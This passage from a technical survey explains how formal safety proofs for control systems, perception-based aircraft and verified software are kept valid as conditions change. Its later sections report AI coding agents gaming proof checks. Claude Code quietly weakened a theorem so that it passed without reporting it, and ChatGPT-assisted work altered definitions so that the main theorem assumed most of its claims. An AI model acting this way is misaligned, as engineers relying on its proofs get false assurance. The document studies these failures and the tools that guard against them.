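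The opposite changes raise the true values, and the calculation can then get stuck. A group of states may count as unsafe only because they lead to one another, and nothing forces the method to clear the whole group. In a test with a deliberately bad starting point, Herbert and colleagues marked every state unsafe, and the result stayed that way. In practice, the method nearly always reached the correct solution.

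| Change | From scratch | Warm start | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger disturbance | 21.4 s | 7.7 s | Exact |
| Larger unsafe zone | 6.4 s | 6.0 s | Exact |
| Weaker control | 6.5 s | 6.0 s | Exact |
| Quadcopter, heavier and in stronger wind | 3.7 hours | 2.8 hours | Exact |
| Weaker disturbance | 6.0 s | 11.7 s | Conservative |
| Smaller unsafe zone | 6.0 s | 9.3 s | Conservative |
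| Stronger control | 6.8 s | 6.1 s | Conservative |
| Quadcopter, lighter and in weaker wind | 0.68 hours | 0.67 hours | Conservative |

The researchers could handle the quadcopter model's ten state variables only because the model separates into two systems of four variables and one of two. They increased the quadcopter's mass by 5% and the bound on the horizontal wind by half. Across all their examples, they report that warm starting gave an average speedup of 1.6 times, though it was slower in two cases.

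Calculating new safety limits for a quadcopter takes 2.8 hours, which is too long to wait in the air. If the wind bound has risen, the unfinished limits aren't safe to use, because the values start too high and some dangerous states still count as safe until the calculation finishes. If the wind bound has fallen, every intermediate result is safe to use. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) uses this property to improve a safety function while the robot is operating. A function that starts out cautious stays safe at every step, and one that doesn't becomes less unsafe.

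The method also needs someone to supply the new bound. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how to derive one from measurements. If new data come from an unchanged system, engineers enlarge the set of assumed disturbances until the model's predicted range contains all the old and new measurements. They then repeat the safety analysis to check whether the larger range still stays far enough from the unsafe states. More data make future behaviour more likely, but not certain, to fall within the range.

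### Safe sets computed in advance

Borquez and colleagues avoid the wait by solving the problem beforehand for a range of conditions. They add each condition that might change, such as wind strength, to the model as an extra state variable that stays constant during a run. One calculation then produces the safe set for every value in the range. During operation, the system measures the current value and looks up the matching set. The extra variable has the same role as the symbol b in the braking proof, except that its range is limited and the calculation is numerical.

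The extra variables would make an ordinary grid even larger, so the team trained a neural network to approximate the values. For two vehicles on a collision course, with three state variables and one parameter, training took an hour and a quarter on one graphics processor, about as long as it took without the parameter. A rocket landing on a drifting platform needed seven variables in all. The largest case had three vehicles, with nine state variables and three parameters for the safe distances between vehicles.

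Borquez and colleagues say they give no formal guarantee for the learned sets, because a network that fits the equations well on average can still be wrong at particular states. They also leave open what to do if the system measures the parameter inaccurately, or if no parameter describes the change.

Each set also assumes that the parameter keeps its current value. In one test, a vehicle fleeing a pursuer lost half of its steering ability partway through the run, when it was already in a state from which the weakened vehicle could not guarantee its escape. With the old set, it kept heading for its goal and the vehicles collided. With the updated set, it took evasive action at once and narrowly got away, but only because the fault cleared in time. To guarantee safety through the failure, the vehicle would have had to stay out of such states beforehand, which is again a handover condition.

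### Enlarging a certified region

Engineers can also train a controller together with a certificate, a second function that proves the controller works. A common certificate is a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target state, positive everywhere else, and falls with every step. A drone whose V always falls must end up at its target, such as hovering at a fixed point.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, represent both the controller and V with neural networks. They choose a box B of states around the target and a threshold ρ. The certified region consists of the states in B where V is below ρ. For each of them, the verifier must show that the next state x′ satisfies

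V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and x′ is in B,

where κ is a positive constant that sets how fast V must fall. This condition is about one step only, so the verifier never has to follow a whole run.

Earlier methods searched for individual states that violate the condition and trained the networks on them. This removes most violations but leaves the networks with loose bounds, which slows the final proof. Shi and colleagues divide B into small boxes and train the networks to improve the verifier's bounds on each box. After a round of training, they split the boxes that remain unproved in two, as in branch and bound, and the final verification starts from the resulting boxes.

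On a model of a drone that moves in a vertical plane, verification time fell from 1.1 hours to 49 seconds, and the certified region became 16 times as large. In a harder version, where the controller has to estimate the drone's state from sensor outputs, the time fell from 8.9 hours to 0.8 hours, and the region became 164 times as large.

Shi and colleagues split a fixed box ever more finely and do not extend it, but their condition would also suit a region that grows in steps. If engineers raise ρ and keep both networks and the box B unchanged, the condition for states below the old threshold stays the same. The proof for those states still holds, and the verifier needs to check only the states between the old and new thresholds. If engineers enlarge B instead, the old proof also holds, because a next state inside the old box is also inside the larger one, and only the added states need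 checking. A guarantee about whole runs can be divided into an old part and a new part here because the certificate reduces it to single steps.

If the check fails on the new states, the networks need more training, which changes their outputs on the old states too. Shi and colleagues note that further training can create violations in boxes that had already passed. The old division into boxes would still be a useful starting point, but every box would need a new proof.

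A stronger disturbance affects the old region too. The condition assumes there is no wind, so the current state exactly determines the next one. Adding gusts changes the possible next states for every x in the region, so none of the old checks would carry over unchanged. A gust could also push the drone away from its target, so it couldn't settle exactly there. Engineers would have to weaken the specification, for example by requiring only that the drone stay within a certain distance of the target.

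## Camera-guided aircraft: separating the proof from what the camera sees

A drone's equations represent wind as a number, so engineers can raise its bound and check the proof again, but they have no such number for rain in front of a camera. An image from the taxiing system described below contains 360 × 200 colour pixels, or 216,000 values. Nobody can write down which values a wet taxiway at night will produce, so a verifier has no defined set of inputs to check.

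Engineers can still prove something useful if they leave the images out of the proof. They divide the system at the point where the neural network outputs its estimate of, for example, the aircraft's distance from the centre line. The proof covers everything after that point and shows that the controller keeps the aircraft safe as long as the estimate's error stays within a stated limit. Engineers then test separately whether the camera and the network stay within that limit. New weather always requires new tests, but it affects the proof only if the errors exceed the limit.

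### A model built from the network's errors

Boeing is developing an experimental system that steers an aircraft along airport taxiways. Its network, TaxiNet, uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is heading. A controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

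Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and TaxiNet with a table of error rates. They grouped positions into five bands and headings into three, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images, and, for each true band, counted how often it estimated each band. The table gives the results for headings.

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
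|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

These rates, similar rates for position, and simple models of the controller and the aircraft form a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. PRISM, a program for analysing such chains, calculates the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

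If the aircraft starts on the centre line and points straight ahead, one wrong estimate is harmless, but two in a row can be dangerous. In this model, the controller has about a 27% chance of turning right by mistake at the first step. The aircraft then points right, and the controller has about a 4% chance of turning right again, which would break the 35-degree limit. So roughly 1% of runs break the limit within two commands. The model is coarse, since each turn moves the aircraft by a whole band, so the 1% figure is not a forecast for a real aircraft.

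Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a runtime guard that rejects an image if certain neurons have values associated with large errors in earlier tests. The system then takes another picture, and aborts after ten rejections in a row. About 82% of the images passed. Among these, TaxiNet put 76% of headings in the right band, compared with 70% without the guard, and the calculated probability of breaking either limit fell.

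The error rates come from a sample and may differ from the true rates, so the researchers calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities. Within two hours, they could do this only for runs of up to four steps. With the rates fixed, PRISM took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps.

All these results assume that the aircraft will see the same mix of images as the sample contains. To use the system at night, engineers have to label night images, which is nearly all of the work, then count the errors again and rerun PRISM.

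### The weakest assumption about the network

A second study left TaxiNet out altogether. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, calculated what any network would have to do to keep the aircraft safe. Their method has three steps:

1. Model the controller and the aircraft as a finite set of states, and allow the estimate to be anything, however wrong.
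2. Check that the aircraft is safe when every estimate is correct, so that any remaining danger must come from perception.
3. Start from the unsafe states and work backwards, ruling out every estimate after which an unsafe state can no longer be avoided.

The remaining sequences of estimates form the weakest assumption. A theorem in the paper shows that the whole system is safe exactly when the camera and the network satisfy this assumption.

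The simplest version has three position bands and three headings, so there are nine possible estimates. The table shows which of them are acceptable. The left side of the taxiway mirrors the right.

| True position and heading | Safe commands | Acceptable estimates |
|---|---|---|
| On the centre line, straight | Any | 9 of 9 |
| On the centre line, heading right | Left, straight | 6 of 9 |
| Right of the centre line, straight | Left, straight | 6 of 9 |
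| Right of the centre line, heading right | Left | 3 of 9 |

An estimate may be wrong as long as it leads to a safe command. In the last row, the network may place the aircraft on the centre line if it also estimates that the aircraft is heading right, because the controller still turns left.

The calculation uses no images and no network, so the table stays the same if developers retrain TaxiNet or the aircraft taxis in fog. They only have to test the new estimates against it. A different controller, aircraft or taxiway width requires repeating the calculation, which took 0.08 seconds on a laptop with three position bands and 82 seconds with 101. Rain needs more care because it can also make the taxiway slippery, which changes how the aircraft moves, and the table depends on a model of that motion.

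The researchers consider it infeasible to prove that a real camera and network satisfy the assumption. They propose using the assumption to test and train networks, and as a runtime monitor. The monitor can't use the table directly, because the aircraft doesn't know its true position, so they calculated a stricter assumption that depends only on the sequence of estimates. In the simplest version, the monitor tracks only seven states, and it aborts the run as soon as the estimates no longer guarantee safety.

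PRISM confirmed that the model never breaks either limit with this monitor. However, with the error rates in the paper's simplest model, the monitor would abort about 8% of runs by the second estimate. The probability of an abort approaches 1 as runs get longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. In bad weather the aircraft would therefore abort more often, and the guarantee would be of little use to an airport that needs aircraft to reach the runway.

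### Perception contracts for landing

The TaxiNet assumption lists acceptable estimates for a handful of bands. Landing involves continuous positions and angles, for which Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois uses perception contracts. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define such a contract as a function M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of permitted estimates. It must meet two conditions:

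- Conformance: for every state and every environment that the contract covers, the system's actual estimate lies in M(x).
- Correctness: the aircraft meets its safety requirement even if the estimate takes any value in M(x) at each step.

A reachability tool can prove correctness, which involves only the controller and the aircraft's motion, but engineers have to test conformance because it involves the images. A larger M makes conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder to prove.

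Li and colleagues applied the method to a simulated aircraft that approaches a runway from 2.3 km away, at a height of 120 m and a speed of 10 m/s. One program finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and another uses them to calculate the aircraft's position and angles. Li and colleagues say this software is well beyond what neural network verifiers can handle. The aircraft must stay inside a series of progressively smaller boxes as it descends, or break off the approach.

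To fit a contract, they sampled positions and lighting conditions and recorded the estimates. An ordinary regression gives the centre of M(x), the typical estimate at x. A second regression gives a radius large enough to include a chosen share of the samples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then limits how far the share in the sample can overstate the true share:

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

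p̂ is the share of n samples that lie inside the contract, p is the true share, and δ is the accepted probability that the inequality fails. Li and colleagues wanted p to be at least 90%, with a gap of 1% between p̂ and p and δ = 0.1%, which takes about 34,500 samples. They used 40,000, and 92.4% of the estimates were inside the contract. The inequality strictly applies only to a contract fixed before sampling, but their algorithm fits the contract to the same samples. Engineers could avoid this by testing the finished contract on new samples.

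The algorithm also searches for the lighting in which the aircraft can land safely. It starts with a wide range of lighting conditions, fits a contract and computes every position the aircraft could reach. The search ends with a proof if all of these positions lie inside the boxes, or with a counterexample if at some moment all of them lie outside. Otherwise, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller sets, removes the lighting conditions with the largest errors, and fits a new contract.

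After 12 rounds, it found an irregularly shaped set of safe conditions. The system generally failed in dim light, but it worked in some dim conditions when the sun was 14 to 23 degrees from the runway direction and made up for the missing light. At the same sun angles in normal daylight, it failed because glare hid the key points. Engineers who tested only the extremes of a lighting range could miss a patch like this in the middle.

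The table compares the results with simulated runs. The drone in the last row flies through a series of gates and uses a different vision system.

| System | Result of the search | Safe runs in the set found | Safe runs outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, starting 118 to 122 m high | Safe set of lighting conditions | 30 of 30 | 2 of 10 |
| Landing, starting 100 to 140 m high | Counterexample | 0 of 30 | – |
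| Drone, varying fog and light | Safe set around clear, bright conditions | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

The first two rows show a widening that failed. The second search covered a larger range of starting heights and distances and found starting positions from which the aircraft could not land safely, even in lighting close to normal.

### What a new visual condition costs

To add dusk to a landing system that already has a proved contract, engineers can collect dusk images taken from known positions, run the network on them and count how many estimates lie inside the contract. If enough do, the old proof also covers dusk. If not, they can improve the network, exclude part of dusk, or enlarge the contract and attempt the correctness proof again. The new proof may fail, because a controller can tolerate only limited error.

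| What changes | Images and statistical bound | Correctness proof |
|---|---|---|
| New weather or light, errors still inside the contract | New images, new bound | Keep |
| New weather or light, errors outside the contract | New images, new bound | Redo with a larger contract |
| Retrained network, errors still inside the contract | Rerun stored test images, new bound | Keep |
| New controller or aircraft | Keep only where the old samples cover the states it reaches | Redo |

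Engineers have to test the new condition separately because p̂ is an average. Suppose they combine 100,000 daytime images with 2,000 taken at dusk, and the contract holds for 95% of the daytime images and none of the dusk images. The combined share would still be 93%, enough to meet a 90% target.

If one contract covers both clear and cloudy weather, a landing that begins in sunshine and ends under cloud needs no handover condition, because the correctness proof allows any error within the contract at every step. The lowest-grip braking rule similarly allows any mixture of surfaces. If engineers use a tighter contract for clear weather than for cloud, they need a handover condition.

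Tighter error bounds leave the controller more room for later widenings. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) calculates them with conformal prediction, which uses errors measured on a test sample to find a bound that the next error will stay below with a chosen probability. Errors vary in size with the system's state, so the method sets different bounds for different states. On a simulated car that must build up momentum to climb a hill, it gave significantly smaller reachable sets than time-dependent bounds did. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) adds an algorithm that divides up the states to make the bounds as tight as possible.

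Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, keep the proved model and measure how well a new environment fits it. Their model gives each error rate a range, such as 29% to 32% for mistaking a straight heading for a left one. A program proves that the system is safe with a probability of at least 1 − β for all rates in these ranges. The researchers then use data from the new environment to calculate the probability, 1 − γ, that its error rates lie within the ranges. In the example, a rate of 31% in fog would be within the range, but 45% would not. With confidence 1 − γ, the system is then safe in the new environment with a probability of at least 1 − β. A poor fit lowers the confidence but does not change the proof. In two simulated test cases, the method reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed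 ones.

A new controller can also change the perception errors, even in the same weather, because it takes the vehicle into different states. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) therefore estimates error rates separately for each state, since those rates don't depend on how often the vehicle visits the state. The paper also notes that conditions in use never exactly match the data used to build a model of perception errors.

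### A sampled bound is not a proof

The correctness proof assumes that every estimate lies inside the contract, but the target for landing was that only 90% would. In the 30 simulated landings inside the safe set, 98.6% of the estimates met the contract. Each landing involved about 1,000 estimates, so about 14 per landing fell outside the contract on average, and the proof strictly covers few, if any, of these landings. All 30 were safe, though one left the set of positions computed by the reachability tool.

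The proof would cover 99% of landings if at most one estimate in 100,000 fell outside the contract. Showing this with the same δ of 0.1% would take about 690,000 independent samples with no misses. The result would apply only to the mix of conditions in the sample, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

Supporters of the method can reply that the braking proof also relies on a measurement of the road's grip. A perception contract states the assumption in metres and degrees, which engineers can measure one image at a time. The proof then covers every possible sequence of permitted errors during a landing, far more than flight tests could try. Burgio and colleagues also conclude that self-driving cars need both formal verification and testing.

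This is a good argument for dividing the work between proof and tests, but the two kinds of measurement aren't equally reliable. Physics limits how far a car's braking can vary on a given surface, whereas a small change in an image can produce a large error in a network's estimate. A contract that holds for 90% of estimates also doesn't guarantee that any particular landing will be safe.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested what happens when the contract fails. They simulated a car that uses a camera to follow its lane and keep its distance from the car in front. For each estimate, the correction uses the contract to find the true states that could have produced it, and the car acts as if the riskiest of them were real. A theorem guarantees safety if the true state is always among those states.

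The team combined three tracks, three controllers and six kinds of weather into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but with real perception software it was safe only in the nine with clear skies and failed in all 45 with rain or fog. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the drive by an average of 2.8%. In the other 12, the true state was at times not among the candidates, so the theorem did not apply. On test data, the candidates included the true state 91.2% of the time.

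On the same tracks and in the same weather, the correction made all 15 rain and fog scenarios safe with one controller, 12 with another and 6 with the third. The results may have differed because the controllers took the car through different states, some of which the training data covered poorly.

Other researchers are trying to extend the proof to the images themselves. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) uses a 3D model of a scene to calculate lower and upper limits for the pixels in all the images a camera could take from a range of positions. A verifier could use these limits as the network's input set, so the proof would cover every view of the modelled scene from those positions. To cover rain, engineers would need to model the scene in the rain and check the model against photographs of the real runway.

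## A verified garbage collector whose central assumption became false

A landing proof still holds in new weather as long as the camera's errors stay within the contract. Sometimes, however, widening the domain falsifies an assumption that the whole proof depends on, and new measurements can't fix that. Engineers then have to find a different assumption that is true in the larger domain and still supports the conclusion. This happened with CertiGC, a garbage collector with a machine-checked proof. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes repairing the proof with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

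### Collecting garbage by generations

A running program creates objects in memory, such as lists and records. An object can contain pointers, which are the addresses of other objects. A garbage collector finds the objects the program can still use by starting from the roots, which are the pointers in the program's variables, and following pointers from object to object. It then frees the memory used by the rest.

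Searching all of memory is slow. Most objects become unreachable soon after they are created, so a generational collector groups objects by age and usually searches only the newest. In CertiGC, new objects start in generation 0. To collect generation 0, CertiGC copies its reachable objects into generation 1, redirects pointers to the copies, and reuses the old space. Objects still reachable when generation 1 is collected move to generation 2, and so on.

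The collector saves time by not searching the older generations. This would be unsafe if an older object held the only pointer to a younger one, because the collector would never find the younger object. *Certifying Graph-Manipulating C Programs via Localizations within Data Structures* (2019) presented a proof of the original collector, a 400-line C program for the verified compiler CertiCoq. That proof could assume that no older object points to a younger one, because programs could not change an object's pointers after creating it. An object could therefore point only to objects that already existed.

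The proof has two layers. The first shows that the C code implements an abstract description of collection, in which memory is a graph of objects and pointers. The second shows that this abstract collection preserves the part of the graph that the program can reach from its roots. The reachable graphs before and after collection are isomorphic, meaning that objects may have new addresses but still point to each other in the same way.

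### Data that can change after creation

Many languages let a program overwrite a pointer in an existing object. Suppose object x is in generation 2 and a new object y is in generation 0. The program changes a field of x to point to y, then discards its own pointer to y. A collector that starts from the roots and skips generation 2 never finds y. It frees y's memory, and x then points to whatever the program stores there next.

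The extended collector prevents this with a write barrier, code that runs whenever the program overwrites a pointer. Each generation has a remembered set, a list of fields in older objects that point into it. The write barrier adds the field (x, k) to generation 0's remembered set. When CertiGC collects generation 0, it treats the listed fields as extra roots, so it finds and copies y.

The new code needed new proofs, but the original assumption that no old object points to a young one was a bigger problem. The program makes it false as soon as x points to y. Wang notes that keeping the assumption would have made the proof easier. However, the result would then have covered only memory without such pointers, and the extension was made to handle them.

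### The new invariant

The repaired proof replaces the assumption with a weaker condition:

for every pointer from an object in generation i to an object in generation j, where i > j, the remembered set of generation j contains the field that holds the pointer.

If there are no such pointers, the condition holds automatically, so it covers both the old domain and the new one. The main theorem's conclusion about objects reachable from the ordinary roots is unchanged. Apart from some extra conditions on the remembered sets, the new theorem therefore refines the old one in the sense of contract theory, because its assumption is weaker and its guarantee is the same.

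The collector also has to preserve the condition. After it collects generation 0, y is in generation 1 and x is still in generation 2, so generation 1's remembered set must now contain (x, k). If the collector later moves y to generation 2, both objects are in the same generation and the pointer needs no entry. CertiGC can safely empty generation 0's remembered set after collecting that generation, because no live object remains there and pointers into other generations are recorded in other sets.

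The proof that reachable objects survive treats the remembered fields as temporary roots. It first shows that collection preserves everything reachable from the ordinary and temporary roots together. Everything reachable from the ordinary roots alone is part of that graph, so collection preserves it too.

*A Verified Generational Garbage Collector for CakeML*, by Sandberg Ericsson, Myreen and Åman Pohjola, describes a collector for another verified compiler, designed from the outset to handle mutable data. Its developers, unlike CertiGC's, did not have to remove an assumption of immutability from a large finished proof.

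### The order of the repair

Human developers began work on the extension in November 2024. By the time Codex joined on 22 April 2026, they had written the remembered sets and verified the function that processes them. The repair started with the C code, because a theorem about the abstract collection is useful only if the C code carries out that collection.

| Dates in 2026 | Part of the proof | Main change |
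|---|---|---|
| 22–26 April | C function that collects one generation | Include the step that follows remembered fields |
| 26–27 April | C loop over the generations | Show that each collection leaves the remembered sets correct |
| 28–29 April | Theorem that reachable objects survive | Replace the old assumption with the new invariant |
| 1 May | Link between the C specification and the theorem | Remove the old assumption there too |
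| 1–3 May | Whole development | Simplify, update and merge |

Codex proposed the new invariant and wrote its first formal definition. Wang then had to decide whether it described what the write barrier guarantees and whether the final theorem would keep its intended meaning. Once Wang accepted the invariant, much of the remaining work was to show that each small operation preserves it. Codex did this well, since it could search the existing proofs, try variants and run Rocq on each.

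Codex could add helper lemmas freely, because Rocq checks them. It had to discuss changes to definitions before making them, and it could add a precondition to a C function only with evidence that the program needed it. Definitions and preconditions determine what a theorem means, so a bad one can make a proof succeed by weakening the result. For example, the function that scans copied objects had a precondition about free space that turned out to be too strong, and the repair removed it.

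### A premise that excluded the new case

Rocq accepted the main theorem on 29 April. Two days later, an audit compared the theorem's assumptions with the preconditions in the C collector's specification. The specification still required that no older object point to a younger one. This requirement carried over into the main loop's invariant and then into the preconditions for collecting each generation. A program with such a pointer would have violated the specification, so the guarantee for the C code would not have applied to it.

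Rocq accepted the proof because the old requirement implies the new invariant. The proof was valid, but it covered a smaller domain than its developers wanted. The requirement came from the original proof, where it had been correct, not from Codex. The repair replaced the requirement with the new invariant throughout the C specification.

After the Ariane 5 failure, the inquiry board recommended writing assumptions down. CertiGC's assumption was already written in a formal language, yet it remained in place until someone looked for it. Engineers can test for outdated assumptions by describing one concrete state from the new domain, such as a memory in which x points to y, and proving that it meets every precondition. That proof would have been impossible under CertiGC's old requirement. One successful example doesn't show that the preconditions allow the whole new domain, but attempting the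 proof can reveal a premise that excludes all the new cases.

### How much work it took

The Codex phase took ten working days and about 59 hours of recorded activity. Codex made 13,305 tool calls, of which 2,131 checked proofs, and received 415 human prompts. About a fifth of the prompts came between 1 and 3 May, after Rocq had accepted the main theorem. The phase added 13,340 lines to the repository and removed 3,557, but the repository doesn't record who wrote which lines. Human developers had earlier added 5,316 lines and removed 2,113.

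This is one case without a comparison group, so it can't show how long the repair would have taken without Codex. Wang also kept the full transcripts private because they contain project discussions. Wang doesn't claim that Codex worked autonomously, which is consistent with the average of about seven prompts per active hour.

### Repair across equivalent definitions

Researchers call the automatic updating of proofs after a program or specification changes "proof repair". *Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that repairs proofs in Coq (now Rocq) after changes to data types. A list, for example, is either empty or an element placed in front of another list. If a programmer swaps the order of these two cases in the definition, it still describes the same lists, but a proof that handles the cases in the old order fails.

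Their tool, Pumpkin Pi, needs an equivalence between the old and new types, which is a pair of translations that undo each other. It uses the equivalence to rewrite the detailed proof that Coq stores, then suggests a new script that people can read and maintain. After some manual preparation, it can also convert proofs about unary numbers into proofs about binary numbers. *Proof Repair across Quotient Type Equivalences* (2023) extends the method to types in which several representations count as the same value.

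A widened type has new members, so it isn't equivalent to the old one. Ringer and colleagues handled this by treating the new type as the old type plus a separate type, Diff, that contains the additions. They tried it on a small programming language that had gained a new kind of expression. The old functions carried over to the old expressions, and the new kind of expression left separate proof obligations. The split is the same as D ∪ Δ, but it produced a very large number of cases and did not yet save time compared with manual repair.

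The split would not have solved CertiGC's problem, because a program's memory can move between the old and new domains during a single run. Pumpkin Pi also starts from an equivalence that someone supplies or the tool finds, but CertiGC lacked an invariant.

### Proofs that fail although nothing important changed

Proofs can also break when the domain and the program's behaviour stay the same. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, measured how often this happens. Their benchmark, RefactorProof, starts from short programs with formal specifications in the proof assistant Lean. Automatic edits to how the programs were written produced 458 variants of 185 programs, and Lean certified that each variant always returns the same result as the original. Mandiga and Li then checked whether the old proofs still worked unchanged.

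The edits gave the result a temporary name, moved code into a helper function, swapped operands (a + b became b + a), or inverted a condition and swapped its branches. The table shows the average share of variants on which a proof still worked. One row covers the human-written proofs that came with the programs, and the others cover proofs by three language models trained for theorem proving.

| Source of the proof | Temporary name | Code moved to a helper | Operands swapped or condition inverted | All edits |
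|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied with the programs | 100% | 4.3% | 44.2% | 47.9% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 100% | 13.3% | 72.2% | 59.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 100% | 26.0% | 67.6% | 64.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 100% | 26.8% | 72.4% | 64.6% |

Each row covers a different set of programs. On the 21 to 25 programs that a model and the supplied proofs had in common, the model's proofs survived 16 to 20 percentage points more often than the supplied ones. This doesn't make the models better at verification, since each proved only 14% to 16% of the original tasks, even with five attempts per program. The supplied proofs cover 46 of the simplest programs, and their writers did not design them to survive changes.

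Most failures after code moved to a helper occurred because the old proof replaced the function's name with its definition, which was now only a call to the helper. Mandiga and Li added the helper's name to the same line of the proof, which repaired 109 of the 139 failures where this edit applied. Among the supplied proofs, the edit repaired 51 of 54.

Even when few proofs survive a change, repairing them can therefore take little work. In RefactorProof, the theorem stays true and the reasoning stays sound, so a tool can fix the text of the proof mechanically. In CertiGC, someone had to replace a false statement before mechanical repair could help. Mandiga and Li didn't test changes to algorithms, data or specifications, which are closer to what widening a system's domain involves.

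### Language models that change the question

Language models can now do much of the mechanical work. *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, proved one of CertiCoq's translation steps correct, using an existing proof of a similar step as a template. The new proof is 7,783 lines long and took about 96 hours, whereas experts had needed several months to write the template's 5,294 lines. The agent worked with high-level guidance, although Paraskevopoulou had to fix two commands by hand in one file.

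The template's argument that the translated program runs forever if the original does didn't transfer. It relied on the translated program taking at least as many steps as the original, but the new translation can take fewer. In one small example, three steps become two. Claude Code did not report the problem at first. It removed the limit on steps from the statement, which made the statement easy to prove but useless for showing that nontermination is preserved. Paraskevopoulou discovered the change only when proving the top-level theorem, and left the preservation of nontermination for future work.

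Such changes can accumulate. In *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026), Woodcock, Leite and colleagues describe using ChatGPT to help verify a controller for two connected water tanks. Isabelle accepted the finished work, which had no gaps marked as unproved. An audit then found that 16 of the 100 original definitions and statements had changed substantially. The main theorem was supposed to establish that the tanks never overflow, that the level settles in time, that it stays settled, and that the system works properly for enough of the time. It proved only the first and assumed the other three. Another change made a completely full tank count as safe.

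Some of the 16 changes were necessary, for example because the original left a concept undefined. The researchers rebuilt the proof with a tool that accepts a repair only if Isabelle accepts it and a separate checker finds no changes outside the permitted parts of the files. *CAPRI* (2026) describes the tool and tests it on twelve repair tasks. The researchers completed all ten proofs that the original plan had left open, but they still have to prove that the controller's actual runs satisfy the conditions the main theorem now assumes.

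Other tools restrict the model in similar ways. *BlueprintRepair* (Khrulev, 2026) lets a model edit the plan of a Lean proof only through ten operations, none of which can change the target theorem. With one model, this method repaired almost as many localized failures as free editing did, and rewriting whole files cost about twice as much per success.

Sun, Yang and Pei (2026), in *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, trained a model to repair proofs of Rust programs. Their checker rejects any repair that changes the program or its specification. The model solved 61.6% of 471 problems on the first attempt and 72.2% within three. It often has to correct an invariant. In one example, a program searches the sorted list 1, 3, 5 for the number 5, and the faulty invariant requires every element from position "high" onwards to be greater than 5. This fails when "high" is the last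 position, because the element there is 5. The model writes out a failing case like this one and then changes the invariant to cover only the elements after "high".

A model can therefore find new invariants, and a wrong guess does no harm here because the verifier rejects it. These invariants exist only inside the proof, but CertiGC's invariant is also a precondition of the collector. If a precondition is too strong, the proof still passes every check but covers a smaller domain.

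Letting a model change the formal description as well has its own risk. *Event-B Agent* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that develops a formal model from written requirements and repairs the model and its proofs together. The tool discharged 97.86% of the proof obligations across 27 systems. The paper also shows how an earlier tool failed on a model of an algorithm that finds the smallest value in a list. The model passed an automatic check, but its algorithm could finish only if the smallest value was 3.

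A checker that protects the specification prevents such shortcuts, but widening a domain requires changing the specification, because the preconditions describe the domain. A tool that protected CertiGC's old preconditions would have rejected the correction that the audit called for. In Woodcock and colleagues' method, a person must approve any such change and name the parts that may be edited. Before approving a wider precondition, engineers can use the proof assistant to prove that the old precondition implies the new one, which ensures that no part of the old domain is lost. For the water tanks, that proof would have required proving the three properties that the changed theorem assumed.

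## Two verified operating-system kernels and the cost of re-proving them

Any proof about a program makes assumptions about the machine that runs it, and a kernel proof makes the most. The kernel is the part of an operating system with full control of the hardware, so nothing protects the rest of the computer from its bugs. Because it divides memory among programs, switches the processor between them and responds when a device needs attention, its proof needs a detailed environment model of the processor, memory and devices. Running the kernel on a new kind of machine widens the proof's domain.

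Researchers have kept the proofs of two kernels, seL4 and xv6, up to date as the code and hardware changed. People wrote the seL4 proofs, while AI agents wrote almost all of the xv6 proofs.

### seL4 and the layers of its proof

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that its developers kept it as small as they could and left everything else, including device drivers, to ordinary programs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe its proof, which they wrote in Isabelle. The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The top one states what each operation must do. The middle one also states how, and the team obtained it by writing a prototype in the programming language Haskell, which a tool translated into Isabelle. The bottom one is the C code, which they wrote by hand to make it fast. The proof shows that each description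 does only what the one above it allows.

A theorem about C code assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly. A later proof removed this assumption by showing that the compiled binary correctly implements the C code, according to a formal model of the ARM processor. The team still assumed that the hardware, boot code, handwritten assembly and cache management were correct.

By 2014 the proofs and specifications came to 480,000 lines, for a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. The team had maintained them for almost a decade while the kernel's requirements, design and code changed.

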